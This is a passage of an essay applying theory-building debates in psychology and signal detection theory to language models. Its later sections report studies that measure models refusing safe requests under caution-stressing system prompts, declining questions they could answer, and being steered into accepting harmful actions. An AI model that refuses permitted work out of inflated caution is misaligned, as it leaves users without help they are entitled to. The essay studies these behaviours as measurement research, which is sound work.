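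Good measurement is not enough to produce cumulative theory, as one of Smith and Little's own examples suggests. In 1947 Bruner and Goodman reported that poor children overestimate the size of coins more than rich children do. Size is easy to measure in physical units, but an attempt to replicate the result two years later failed, and a later study partly reversed it. Smith and Little blame the lack of any account of how valuing money would change what a child sees. By contrast, the Rescorla-Wagner model relied on a weak measure of learning, but its equation led researchers to overexpectation.

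## Formalism, choice of question and subject matter as rival explanations

Good measurement and many trials per person can explain only part of what the five areas achieved. The debate about a "theory crisis" in psychology has produced three other explanations. Some psychologists credit the equations, some credit the choice of what to explain, and some think the successful areas had easier subject matter.

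### Equations that commit a theory

The argument for formalism begins with the link between a theory and its test. *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) distinguishes theory-testing research from discovery-oriented research. In theory-testing research, the theory strongly implies the prediction, so a failed prediction counts against the theory. In discovery-oriented research, the theory only suggests where an effect might turn up, so researchers who find nothing can look elsewhere and keep the theory.

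Suppose an effect would appear half the time even if the theory were false. If the theory makes the effect 95% probable, failing to find it divides the odds that the theory is true by ten. If the theory makes it only 60% probable, the same failure lowers the odds by a fifth.

Verbal theories are usually only weakly linked to their tests, because words leave many choices open. *From work stress to disease* gives the example of cognitive dissonance theory, which predicts that people change an attitude that conflicts with their behavior. The theory doesn't specify whether the attitude changes at a constant speed or changes quickly and then levels off. Lewandowsky and Farrell tried to turn Baddeley's phonological loop into equations and counted at least 144 versions, according to EFPSA's *A conceptual introduction to mathematical modeling of cognition* (2017). Just seven yes-or-no choices would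 already give 128.

Anyone who writes an equation has to make these choices, and the predictions then follow by calculation. On this view, researchers in the five areas made progress because they could find out exactly where they were wrong.

Robinaugh and colleagues think this also explains why Meehl's advice had so little effect. He told psychologists to test risky predictions but didn't give them the tools to build theories that make such predictions. Guest and Martin add that people often don't know what their own theory implies until they compute it. They give an example from social media, where many people were surprised that one large pizza was a better deal than multiple smaller ones. Most of them had learned the formula for the area of a circle, but they had compared the number of pizzas. Scientists who agree on a theory in words may likewise have different models in mind.

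The Rescorla-Wagner model is a good example of what an equation can add to a verbal theory. Kamin had already said that animals learn from surprise, but predicting overexpectation required the model's summed prediction error.

Oude Maatman accepts that formal models are useful but denies that they can solve the theory crisis. He sees two problems in the crisis. Too many theories could have made the same successful prediction, and a failed prediction can be blamed on too many things besides the theory. Equations help with the first problem, because few rival theories will predict the same exact number, but they help much less with the second.

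Putting stress into an equation as S doesn't settle whether the theory is about a state of the body or a feeling. If stress is a state of the body, the hormone cortisol measures it fairly directly. If it is a feeling, cortisol is at best an indirect measure, and injecting someone with cortisol may not make them stressed. An exact prediction also needs an exact measurement, so when a precise model of a vague concept fails, its defenders can have even more to blame besides the theory. A theory can also be specific without being mathematical. Oude Maatman's example is the double helix, which was a risky claim about the shape of a molecule and turned out to be true.

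Eronen and Bringmann make a similar point with memetics, the study of how ideas spread by copying. Memetics has clear mathematical models but no clear definition of a meme. Meanwhile, biologists have done very well with non-mathematical theories, such as the theory of how nerve cells signal across synapses.

These objections show that formalism isn't enough and that some sciences can do without it. I would not conclude that psychologists must always clarify their concepts before writing equations. In research on belief bias, psychologists measured reasoning by the difference between hit and false-alarm rates for about three decades before a formal model revealed what that measure assumed. *Anatomy of a Psychological Theory* (Grahek et al., 2021) recommends building theories through both computational modeling and construct validation, which means checking that a test measures what it should.

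### Abilities before effects

Van Rooij and Baggio argue that the problem starts earlier, when researchers choose what to explain. We know without experiments that people can learn languages and recognize faces. Effects are mostly by-products of how such capacities work, just as the doubled computing time was a by-product of multiplying by repeated addition. Psychologists who collect effects in the hope of building a theory later will therefore mostly collect the wrong ones.

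They recommend first describing the capacity precisely, as a function that turns inputs into outputs. This follows the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from the procedure it uses and from the physical machinery that carries the procedure out. Researchers can then check whether the description is plausible before they run any experiments.

Their example is an animal that visits a set of feeding sites and returns home, in an order that gives it more energy from food than it uses on the trip. Five sites can be visited in 120 orders, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. Trying every order soon becomes impossible, and cleverer methods for this kind of problem also become too slow in the worst cases, so no animal can have even this modest-sounding ability as described.

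The theorist therefore has to add a restriction. Perhaps the animal can handle at most five sites, or perhaps it can handle more as long as every site has plenty of food. The two versions predict failure under different conditions, so the theory has become easier to test even though nobody has collected data.

Signal detection theory and the diffusion model fit this account well. Engineers had worked out how to detect a signal in noise, and Wald had worked out how to reach a decision with the fewest observations, before psychologists asked whether people do something similar. Shepard's law can also be derived from what an animal needs to infer. The other cases fit less well. Rescorla and Wagner were trying to explain an effect, blocking. Fechner built on a regularity that Weber had already found, and the modelers of working memory eventually agreed on a list of effects that every model should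 reproduce. Starting with a capacity seems to be a good way to build a theory, but not the only one.

Eronen and Bringmann recommend nearly the reverse order. They distinguish data from *phenomena*, the stable patterns that researchers infer from data, and argue that a field needs many secure phenomena to rule out bad theories. Copernicus and Galileo had centuries of planetary observations to explain. Darwin had fossils, the birds of the Galápagos and the experience of pigeon and cattle breeders. Many areas of psychology have no such body of facts, so almost any theory is compatible with what people know.

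Others have since argued that psychologists should establish phenomena before explaining them. Rubin objects that researchers need explanations even at the first stage. They can't call a finding surprising without checking whether an existing theory already explains it. A guess about the cause also suggests where a finding should hold and where it shouldn't. For instance, if men have higher self-esteem than women because of higher social status, the difference should disappear where men's status is no higher than women's.

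The history of conditioning research supports Rubin here. Researchers discovered blocking before the equation existed, but the equation predicted overexpectation, which they probably would have had no other reason to look for.

### An easier subject

The third explanation is that the successful areas had simpler subject matter. Sanbonmatsu, Cooley and Butner (2021), in *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science*, consider complexity the biggest difficulty in studying behavior, ahead of ethical limits and lack of money. If ten features of a social situation matter, and each can be present or absent, there are 1,024 situations to study. A theory that covers all of them has to leave out most of what determines behavior in any one of them, while a model that includes those details will be precise but apply to only a few.

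*Redefining Science* uses this trade-off between generality and precision to explain why the social sciences have fewer laws than physics. It rejects the common excuse that the social sciences are young. On that point it disagrees with *Beyond Statistical Ritual*, which says the crisis Meehl saw is typical of a maturing science.

Sanbonmatsu and his co-authors go further in *There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science*. They argue that a crisis is temporary, whereas psychologists have known for decades about the weaknesses of their theories, which will not go away. They welcome formal models as a way to improve prediction but insist that models are not theories. They also think that psychological theory is cumulative, because research has produced an enormous body of knowledge about mental processes and effects. This may be true, but it is a weaker kind of accumulation than Meehl wanted,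 because a body of knowledge can grow even if none of its theories predict a quantity.

On this view the five areas did well because they studied things like a flash on a plain background, where little else matters.

Eronen and Bringmann give a more specific reason why some subjects are easier. To show that one thing causes another, an experimenter has to change the first without also changing other causes of the second. An experimenter can make a tone louder while keeping everything else in the room the same, but nobody can reduce a person's feeling of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety. They call manipulations that affect several possible causes at once "fat-handed". In research on ego depletion, for example, resisting a plate of cookies may use up participants' self-control, but it may also simply annoy them.

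Eronen and Bringmann explicitly exempt experiments that manipulate external things and record the psychological result. Most of the experiments in the five areas did this. One well-known exception is the instruction to hurry, which experimenters use to change how cautious people are. Caution is a mental state, and in several studies the instruction also changed the diffusion model's drift rate, a problem Eronen and Bringmann would expect with this kind of manipulation.

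However, researchers created some of the simplicity themselves. Vision is complex, but psychophysicists made it manageable by replacing landscapes with gray patches, and they accepted that their results might not apply to landscapes. Feest (2024) thinks both sides of the debate describe the subject too narrowly, one as a set of stable effects and the other as sheer complexity. She would center both theory and method on how behavior depends on context.

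Complexity also can't explain why some social subjects have precise theories and others don't. *From Discovery to Justification* reports that none of the 51 theories in a handbook of social psychology could make precise predictions. It also reports that a two-volume work on small groups contained eleven theories that could, along with ten vaguer ones, even though a group is hardly simpler than the people in it.

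Jolly and Chang (2018), in *The Flatland Fallacy*, suspect that training is part of the reason. Psychology students mostly learn to design two-factor experiments and compare the averages, and psychologists then propose two-factor theories of emotion, morality, learning and much else. Jolly and Chang's counterexample is prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky used explicit curves to describe how people value gains and losses.

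### Hull's equations

Formalism was not enough to make Clark Hull's theory of learning last. Hull, a psychologist at Yale, presented it in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) as a list of postulates with equations, from which he derived predictions about rats in mazes and boxes. It was the leading theory of learning in American psychology in the 1940s, but within about twenty years most researchers had stopped using it.

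In Hull's theory, an animal's *habit strength* H grows with every rewarded trial, and each trial closes a fixed fraction f of the gap to a limit M:

ΔH = f(M − H)

The tendency to respond, E, is this habit multiplied by a drive D such as hunger:

E = D × H

Because the two are multiplied, a starving rat that has learned nothing and a well-trained rat that isn't hungry will both do nothing.

At first Hull let the limit M depend on the size of the reward. Suppose M is 50 for a small reward and 100 for a large one, and f is 0.1. A rat with long experience of the small reward has a habit strength of 50. When the reward becomes large, its habit strength rises to 55 after one trial and about 70 after five. But Leo Crespi had found in 1942 that rats adjust their running speed to a new reward much more abruptly. Hull later moved the size of the reward into a separate multiplier K, for incentive,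 which can change quickly:

E = D × K × H

This looks like the kind of repair that Meehl admired, since Hull located the mistake and changed one assumption. But K also made other failures easier to explain away. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had shown that after rats had wandered through a maze without food, they ran it almost perfectly soon after food was introduced. A defender of Hull could say that some small reward, such as being taken out of the maze, had built the habit all along, and that the food merely raised K. In a long 1954 critique, Sigmund Koch argued that although Hull's equations looked exact, he had never tied his variables firmly to anything measurable.

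Hull's failure is strong evidence for Oude Maatman's objection. It also suggests that neither choice of question nor subject matter is a sufficient explanation, because Hull wanted to explain a capacity, learning, and his rats were as easy to isolate as Kamin's.

Still, part of Hull's theory survived. For a single cue, the Rescorla-Wagner equation has the same form as Hull's growth rule. Its main novelty was to make all the cues present share one gap, between their combined strength and the maximum. Research on level of aspiration left nothing that anyone could reuse in this way. Formalism made it possible to keep one part of Hull's system even though the system as a whole failed.

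### Personality traits that replicate

Personality research is nearly the opposite case, with reliable findings and little theory of what produces them. Christopher Soto (not the Soto in the dispute about blocking) tested 78 published links between personality and life outcomes in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019). The traits were the "Big Five", which include extraversion and conscientiousness, and the samples typically had about 1,500 people. He replicated 87% of the links, and they were typically 77% as strong as in the original studies. The Open Science Collaboration found much lower replication rates in both social and cognitive psychology.

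The comparison makes personality research look somewhat better than it should, because with 1,500 people a correlation of only about 0.05 is statistically significant, and Meehl had shown that almost everything in a survey correlates with everything else. The links also kept most of their original strength, which is more impressive.

Personality psychologists also use plenty of mathematics. They found the Big Five traits with factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together across people. The Big Five describe how people differ, but they don't model the processes that lead a conscientious person to get up when the alarm rings and someone else to stay in bed. A few researchers have modeled such processes, including Stephen Read and colleagues, who built a neural network, but this work is a small part of the field. Rich (2024), in *The Whys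 and Hows of Theory*, notes that in psychology generally, too, most of the new mathematics has gone into statistics rather than theories.

Personality research therefore has stable phenomena and large samples but not much explanatory theory. Eronen and Bringmann never claimed that phenomena are sufficient for theory, but this case weakens the hope that theory will follow once the facts are secure. It fits better with van Rooij and Baggio's view that theories should explain capacities, because a correlation between conscientiousness and health is not a capacity. It also fits the view that some subjects are harder to study, because an experimenter can't change how conscientious someone is while keeping the rest of their personality the same. We can't tell from personality research alone which of these two reasons matters more.

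### A diffusion model of the decision to shoot

Social psychologists have also borrowed a model from one of the successful areas, which tests more directly whether social subjects are too complex for such theories. Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced the "shooter" task in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). In this simple video game, a man appears against a background such as a park or train station, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet or phone. The player has to press one button to shoot if the man is armed and another to leave him alone if he is not. Some of the men are Black and some are White, and race is unrelated to who is armed.

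With a fairly generous time limit, players were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to decide against shooting unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. With a shorter limit, players mistakenly shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. A 2015 meta-analysis of 42 studies by Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin found small differences in speed in the same directions, and a lower criterion for shooting Black men.

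The verbal explanation is that a stereotype linking Black men with danger influences the decision, but it doesn't specify how. Players might lean toward shooting before they have seen the object, which would shift the starting point in a diffusion model. Or the stereotype might affect the evidence itself, which would change the drift rate. Correll and colleagues fitted a diffusion model in *Stereotypic vision* (2015), as did Timothy Pleskac, Joseph Cesario and David Johnson in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (2018). Both teams found that race affected the drift rate.

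That result can explain why the bias appears sometimes in speed and sometimes in errors. Suppose the drift rate toward the correct answer is 2 when an unarmed man is White and 1.8 when he is Black. With the noise s set to 1 and an unbiased starting point, the formulas for the basic diffusion model give these values.

| Boundary separation | White men shot by mistake | Black men shot by mistake | Extra decision time when the man is Black |
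|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (hurried) | 17% | 19% | 0.004 seconds |
| 3 (careful) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.08 seconds |

When players hurry, the small change in drift rate produces about two extra errors per hundred trials and hardly any difference in response time. When they are careful, they make almost no errors, but the difference in response time is twenty times as large. Without the model, these two patterns could look like two different biases.

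Researchers disagree about what the drift rate means here. Correll and colleagues argued that stereotypes help people make sense of an unclear image. They also tracked players' eyes and found that they settled for a less clear view of the object when it matched the stereotype. The eye tracking adds useful evidence because Chen and Rahnev's experiment with printed numbers had shown that a biased drift rate doesn't have to come from perception.

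It is also unclear how well the game's results apply to police. In a 2007 study by Correll and colleagues, Denver officers showed the bias in their response times but set about the same criterion for Black and White men. When Lois James and colleagues had officers respond to filmed scenes in a realistic simulator, the officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White suspects. Officers may behave differently in a more realistic setting, or they may be more careful when they can guess what a study is about.

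The shooter task counts against the strongest version of the claim about subject matter. Race and violence are among the most complicated social subjects, yet a model from memory research explained something that the verbal theory had not. But Correll and colleagues first had to turn the situation into a quick choice between two buttons, so the success also depended on isolating a small part of the problem. Only half of the explanation is formal, because the diffusion model turns a change in drift rate into errors and response times, but no equation predicts how large a change a given stereotype will cause.

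### Newell's complaint and the example of economics

All these comparisons assume that cumulative areas of psychology really differ from the rest. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave reason to doubt this in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973). He praised a set of experiments on perception, memory and problem solving as excellent work, but complained that the research "didn't seem able to cumulate", in a passage that Rich quotes. Psychologists kept discovering phenomena and asking either-or questions about them, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once, but the answers never added up to an account of the mind.

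Newell was criticizing experimental psychology, including some of the research that people now hold up as a model for social psychology. His complaint still partly applies. The long argument over whether visual memory has slots or a shared resource looks a lot like the either-or questions he criticized, and many cognitive findings failed to replicate in the Open Science Collaboration's project. So the contrast is between a few lines of research and most of psychology, including much of cognitive psychology.

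Subject matter is a weaker explanation, because memory and quick decisions were no more complex in 1973 than they were ten years later. Over that decade, more researchers built models that carry out a whole task, roughly as Newell had recommended, and some used the same model for many tasks. Ratcliff published his diffusion model five years after Newell's complaint. Better computers also helped, so the timing doesn't prove that formal models made the difference, but it fits that explanation best.

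Economics is even stronger evidence against the view that complexity prevents cumulative theory. Rich describes both the economy and the mind as complex *open systems*, in which something outside the model can always matter. Economists deal with this by leaving nearly everything out at first. A model of the ice cream market might start with the weather and the cost of ingredients, and a later one might add the growing number of people who avoid animal products. Because most economists assume that people make consistent choices to get what they want, it is usually clear how a new model relates to the old ones. Over time, economists build what Rich calls a library of models.

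*A problem in theory* (2019) argues that psychology needs a similar shared framework and suggests one based on how genes and culture evolve together. Such frameworks have drawbacks. Rich warns that mainstream economists hardly notice work that uses other methods, even when it could help them.

A strong theoretical tradition should also make findings more reliable, because it helps researchers pick hypotheses that are likely to be true. For example, assume that studies detect 80% of true effects and have a false-positive rate of 5%. The share of positive results that are correct then rises from 64% when one in ten of the tested hypotheses is true to 94% when half are.

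The evidence that economics has benefited in this way is weak. Rich cites a comparison in which economics experiments replicated much better than psychology experiments in two of three projects, but the projects used different methods. Independent replications are rare in economics, and many experiments follow the original model so closely that they reveal little about how people behave in other settings.

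Economics therefore shows that researchers can build on one another's models even when their subject is very complex, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so leads to precise predictions. An economist can extend the ice cream model to include people who avoid animal products without checking whether estimates from one city hold in another. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues would expect that they often don't.

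## Sensitivity and criterion measured in language models

On a test of when to call an outside tool, such as a weather service, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model should call the tool more often or less.

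Signal detection theory can separate such cases only if a model's criterion can change while its sensitivity stays the same. In people, changing payoffs or base rates mostly does this. Several studies from 2026 looked for something that does the same in a language model.

### Temperature changes the answers too

Temperature looks like a natural way to shift the criterion without changing sensitivity, because it changes how random the choice of each token is but not the model's underlying scores for the tokens. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, predicted this result before collecting any data. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. Correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise. The evidence was the average log probability of the tokens in the answer, so sensitivity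 here means how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The criterion shifted from about −2.9 at the lowest temperature to as high as −1.4 at the highest. But the area under the ROC curve also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15, and Cacioli had decided in advance to treat changes of up to 0.016 as no change. The models did not know more at high temperatures, and one model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%.

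A higher temperature can make the model give a different answer, which changes what counts as signal and what counts as noise. An experimenter would create the same problem by paying a listener to be more cautious and swapping some of the tones at the same time. The result is therefore evidence against using temperature to move the criterion, but only weak evidence against the theory.

The measure of evidence, an answer's probability, is also flawed because it depends on whether the model would have worded the answer that way as well as on whether the answer is true. In most conditions, the correct answers from the answer key got no higher probabilities than the models' own wrong answers, although they did much better than randomly chosen wrong answers.

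Cacioli also found the asymmetry known from recognition memory. The slopes of the ROC curves suggest that the evidence for correct answers was about 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out as the evidence for incorrect ones. When the spreads are this unequal, a small change in a model's d′ may reflect only a shift in its criterion.

### Is the action warranted?

Dong and colleagues wanted a scale of evidence that does not depend on the model. They described physical situations and asked whether using a certain tool would be wise. Each situation has a value v, the number of steps away from normal, and each tool changes it by t. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings things to normal:

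ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it back to normal, so ΔU = 2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps makes it worse, so ΔU = −3. In a dangerously wet room, with v = 3, the humidifier has ΔU = −2 and the dehumidifier has ΔU = 3. Both rooms require the same facts about the tools, but the right answers are reversed. Language models estimated each tool's effect, and the rule then gave all the answers.

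For each of 44 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, Dong and colleagues fitted a psychometric function:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the point where the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion. Within most model families, the slope rose with model size, for example from 0.34 to 0.58 between the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The slope also predicted sensitivity on three of four outside benchmarks about when to act, the kind of transfer between tasks that Meehl found missing in soft psychology. The criterion did not transfer. A model's τ had essentially no correlation with its criterion on three of the benchmarks, and the moderate correlation on the fourth depended on three models.

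The smooth curve also describes the answers poorly. The rate of yes answers jumped between ΔU = −1 and ΔU = 0 and was flat on either side, and no model said yes reliably more often at 3 than at 1. A step function predicted new answers just as well as the curve. The models therefore responded to whether an action helped or hurt but not to how much, and they accepted actions that left things no better or worse about as often as helpful ones. This means that ΔU does not measure the evidence inside the model, though that evidence may still come in more than two grades.

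Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by *steering*, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. They found the direction by comparing activations when the model was about to answer yes with those when it was about to answer no. On 600 tool-calling examples, steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. Steering made all five models in the main test more likely to act, though two changed very little.

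Sensitivity stayed nearly constant in this test partly because the researchers chose each model's steering strength from those that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, then removed the steering. On the half of the questions held out of training, Qwen3-8B's τ fell from 2.33 to −2.11, while a went from 0.47 to 0.55. Based on the fitted curves, it would accept 94% of the most helpful actions instead of 58%, but also 38% of the most harmful ones instead of 8%. Its accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%.

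None of the four models showed a significant change in a. A nonsignificant change can still be real, so Dong and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a change larger than 0.12, and they could for only two of the models. On five outside benchmarks, the area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value for every model, although all four had become more likely to act. This is the best evidence so far that training can move a language model's criterion with little change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers also moved the criterion, but it raised sensitivity too.

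A model can have a high criterion because it is biased towards answering "no", rather than because it is reluctant to act. Dong and colleagues separated these two causes by also asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Suppose a model's criterion is 4 on the normal questions and −3 on the reversed ones, where "no" counts as acting. The average, 0.5, measures its reluctance to act, and half the difference, 3.5, measures its bias towards "no". Four of the 16 models roughly fit this pattern. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after the correction.

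### System prompts and refusals

Developers usually adjust a model's caution with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested thirteen models on safe and unsafe requests, using 72 system prompts written for the study. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of clarity. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

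Prompts that stressed refusal gave an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. At a typical d′ of 2.4, this means that models refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the refusal prompts, compared with about 74% and 4% under the answering prompts. Average d′ varied much less, from 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight priorities. Clearer instructions also made models more likely to refuse, but average d′ hardly changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 for the three levels of clarity.

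The small differences in d′ are uncertain, partly because only outright refusals counted as refusals. If a model responded to a dangerous request by asking what the user had in mind or by offering a safe alternative, the response counted as a miss. Prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47% and also produced one of the lowest values of d′, possibly because of this scoring. A small language model did the scoring, and it agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 responses.

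The three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received 28 to 30 requests each, while the ten open models received 850, so d′ cannot be compared between the two groups. The main result held when Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests. The result may not hold for every kind of instruction. Cacioli had also tried prompts that asked for bolder or more cautious answers, and the cautious prompt barely moved the criterion and slightly lowered sensitivity.

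### Base rates and evidence used in reverse

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and tried to move their criterion by stating base rates. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock scored each text as the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human", rather than counting answers, and calculated d′ from the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the criterion.

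Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, with an average change of 1.19 across all 72. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both base rates, so no shift in criterion could be seen. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, but 28 of the 72 changes were statistically reliable, and about four would be expected by chance. Laubrock's conclusion that the theory's assumption holds "approximately" seems right. It would be a mistake to treat a sensitivity difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two prompts as a difference in ability.

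If someone believes the stated rates and wants to be right, a change from 20% to 80% multiplies their odds of "AI" by 16, so their score should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' scores rose by 6% to 51% of this amount. People judging logic problems with misleading base rates also shifted too little. After post-training, five of the six models shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as they should have, though the size of the excess depended on the wording.

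Many of the d′ values were below zero. The post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 for the newspaper segments, which means that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text only about 24% of the time. A biased criterion can't produce a negative d′, because a preference for "human" lowers the "AI" scores of all texts equally and leaves their order unchanged. At worst, it makes the model call everything human. Sensitivity falls below chance only if whatever distinguishes AI texts lowers their "AI" scores.

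The models' internal activations contained the information needed to tell AI text from human text. Laubrock trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take these activations as input, and they separated the newspaper segments with a median d′ of 2.66. A classifier that used only word frequencies also separated them, so the clues were in ordinary vocabulary and style. The clues differ between kinds of text. In the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI messages used more verbs than the human ones. A probe trained on the newspaper segments rated the human chat messages as more AI-like than the AI ones, so a model that applies one stereotype of AI writing everywhere will do well on some texts and worse than chance on others.

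Training can affect whether a model orders items correctly or backward. After Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labeled news texts to one base model's training data, the model judged the newspaper segments and textbook summaries better but now ordered the chat messages backward. Ordinary post-training lowered d′ for authorship by 0.34 on average. However, it corrected the answers of several base models that had badly judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including those that had answered badly.

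### What a guessing rate leaves out

Confusion between sensitivity and criterion also affects one of the best-known measures of whether models make things up. The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in areas such as law, health and software, and reports a "hallucination rate":

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

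The questions all have answers. Of those a model didn't answer correctly, this rate is the share on which it guessed instead of admitting it didn't know. In fall 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model can have a low error rate because it can tell which questions it would get wrong, or because it rarely answers. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out. In signal detection terms, the signal is a question the model would get right if it tried, and a "yes" response means answering. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes these questions from ones it would get wrong, and the criterion, c, measures its bias against answering.

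Two hypothetical models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer everything. The first answers ten questions at random and gets six right and four wrong. Its wrong answers make up 4 of the 94 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 4%. The second answers 54 of the 60 questions it would get right and two of the 40 it would get wrong, so its rate is 2/46, also 4%. d′ is zero for the first model and about 2.9 for the second.

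Accuracy distinguishes the first model, which answers only 6% of the questions correctly. But accuracy and the guessing rate together still don't determine a model's sensitivity. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54. If that is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left about 37% unanswered or partly answered. The published figures don't show how it would do if it had to answer those as well. If it got only five of the 37 right, its d′ would be about 2.6. If it got 25 right, its d′ would be about 1.1, and it would have left many questions unanswered that it could have answered correctly.

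Equal accuracy doesn't show equal knowledge either. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of its questions correctly, and took this to mean that they had equal knowledge. But Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. If Llama would have been right as often on the questions it declined as on those it answered, it knew 56% of the answers.

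Changes over time are a little easier to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. If a model had only become more reluctant to answer, it would skip some questions it could have answered, so its accuracy should fall or stay the same. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have learned more facts or become better at telling what it knows, but we can't tell which from these two figures.

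A better test includes unanswerable questions and reports both kinds of mistake, as *Know2Guess* (2026) does. The table shows three of the models it tested, with d′ and c calculated from their answer rates. Qwen3-8B answered none of the unanswerable questions, so its d′ and c are calculated as if it had answered half a question out of about 200.

| Model | Answers answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions | d′ | c |
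|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 8% | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 0% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 19% | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Qwen3-8B has the best guessing rate of the three models. Its d′ indicates that it separates questions it should answer from questions it should skip about as well as Qwen3.5-9B does, but its criterion is so strict that it declines more than a third of the questions it should answer. Qwen2.5-3B declines almost as many and is much worse at separating the two kinds.

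### A description of performance or a mechanism?

Cacioli calls the comparison between a language model and a human observer "functional, not literal". On this view, d′ summarizes how well a model's answers separate two kinds of question, and nothing inside the model has to correspond to d′. All the calculations above are valid in this sense.

The stronger claim is that the model really computes an amount of evidence and compares it with a threshold. Psychologists can only infer such a quantity in people, but researchers can read a model's score for each answer directly. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) measured this score in assistants that remember users' preferences and have to decide which ones to apply, such as whether a user's fondness for jokes should influence a letter to the bank. The score was the log probability of "Apply" minus that of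 "Suppress". Telling a model that it would also have to write the reply raised the score in all 12 combinations of four models and three data sets. Subtracting a constant from the score corrected many of the resulting errors. In the most extreme case, the model suppressed 71% of unsuitable preferences, up from 15%.

Here the criterion is more than a summary, because moving a threshold is the same as subtracting a constant from the score. The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. The change in the area under the ROC curve was within the margin of error in 11 of the 12 cases, but some margins were as wide as 0.12, and nine of the changes were decreases. Asking for a reply may well also reduce the models' sensitivity a little.

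Even a score taken directly from the model does not measure everything the model has picked up. For the newspaper segments, Laubrock's probes found a d′ above 1.6 in every model, yet the answers from several of those models had a d′ below zero. Those answers don't show that the models couldn't tell the texts apart, nor do the probes show that the models could use the difference. Gupta and Tanwisuth similarly caution that their d′ measures how well refusals separate safe from unsafe requests, not whether a model recognizes harm.

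To find out why the answers had changed, Laubrock copied internal activations between a base model and the same model after the first stage of post-training. In both models tested this way, from about the middle layers on, copying the activations for the text made no difference, but copying those for the question after it carried over most or all of the change in d′. Post-training had changed how these models used the text to answer the question, which could not be learned from d′ alone.

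## Learning, decision time, memory and magnitude in language models

A researcher can calculate d′ and c for a language model without knowing how the model produces its answers. The other four theories have the same limitation, because a model can produce a human-looking curve for entirely different reasons. The link between theory and model is strongest for learning, since some language models contain an equation identical to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. For decision time, memory and magnitude, researchers have found at most similar curves, and in memory the usual human pattern is reversed.

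### The Rescorla-Wagner rule inside attention

*Attention* is the part of a language model that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a *key*, which works like a label, a *value*, which is the content stored under that label, and a *query*, which looks up earlier content. In a variant known as *linear attention*, the model keeps a single table of numbers, S, and adds each new key k and value v to it:

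S(new) = S + kᵀv

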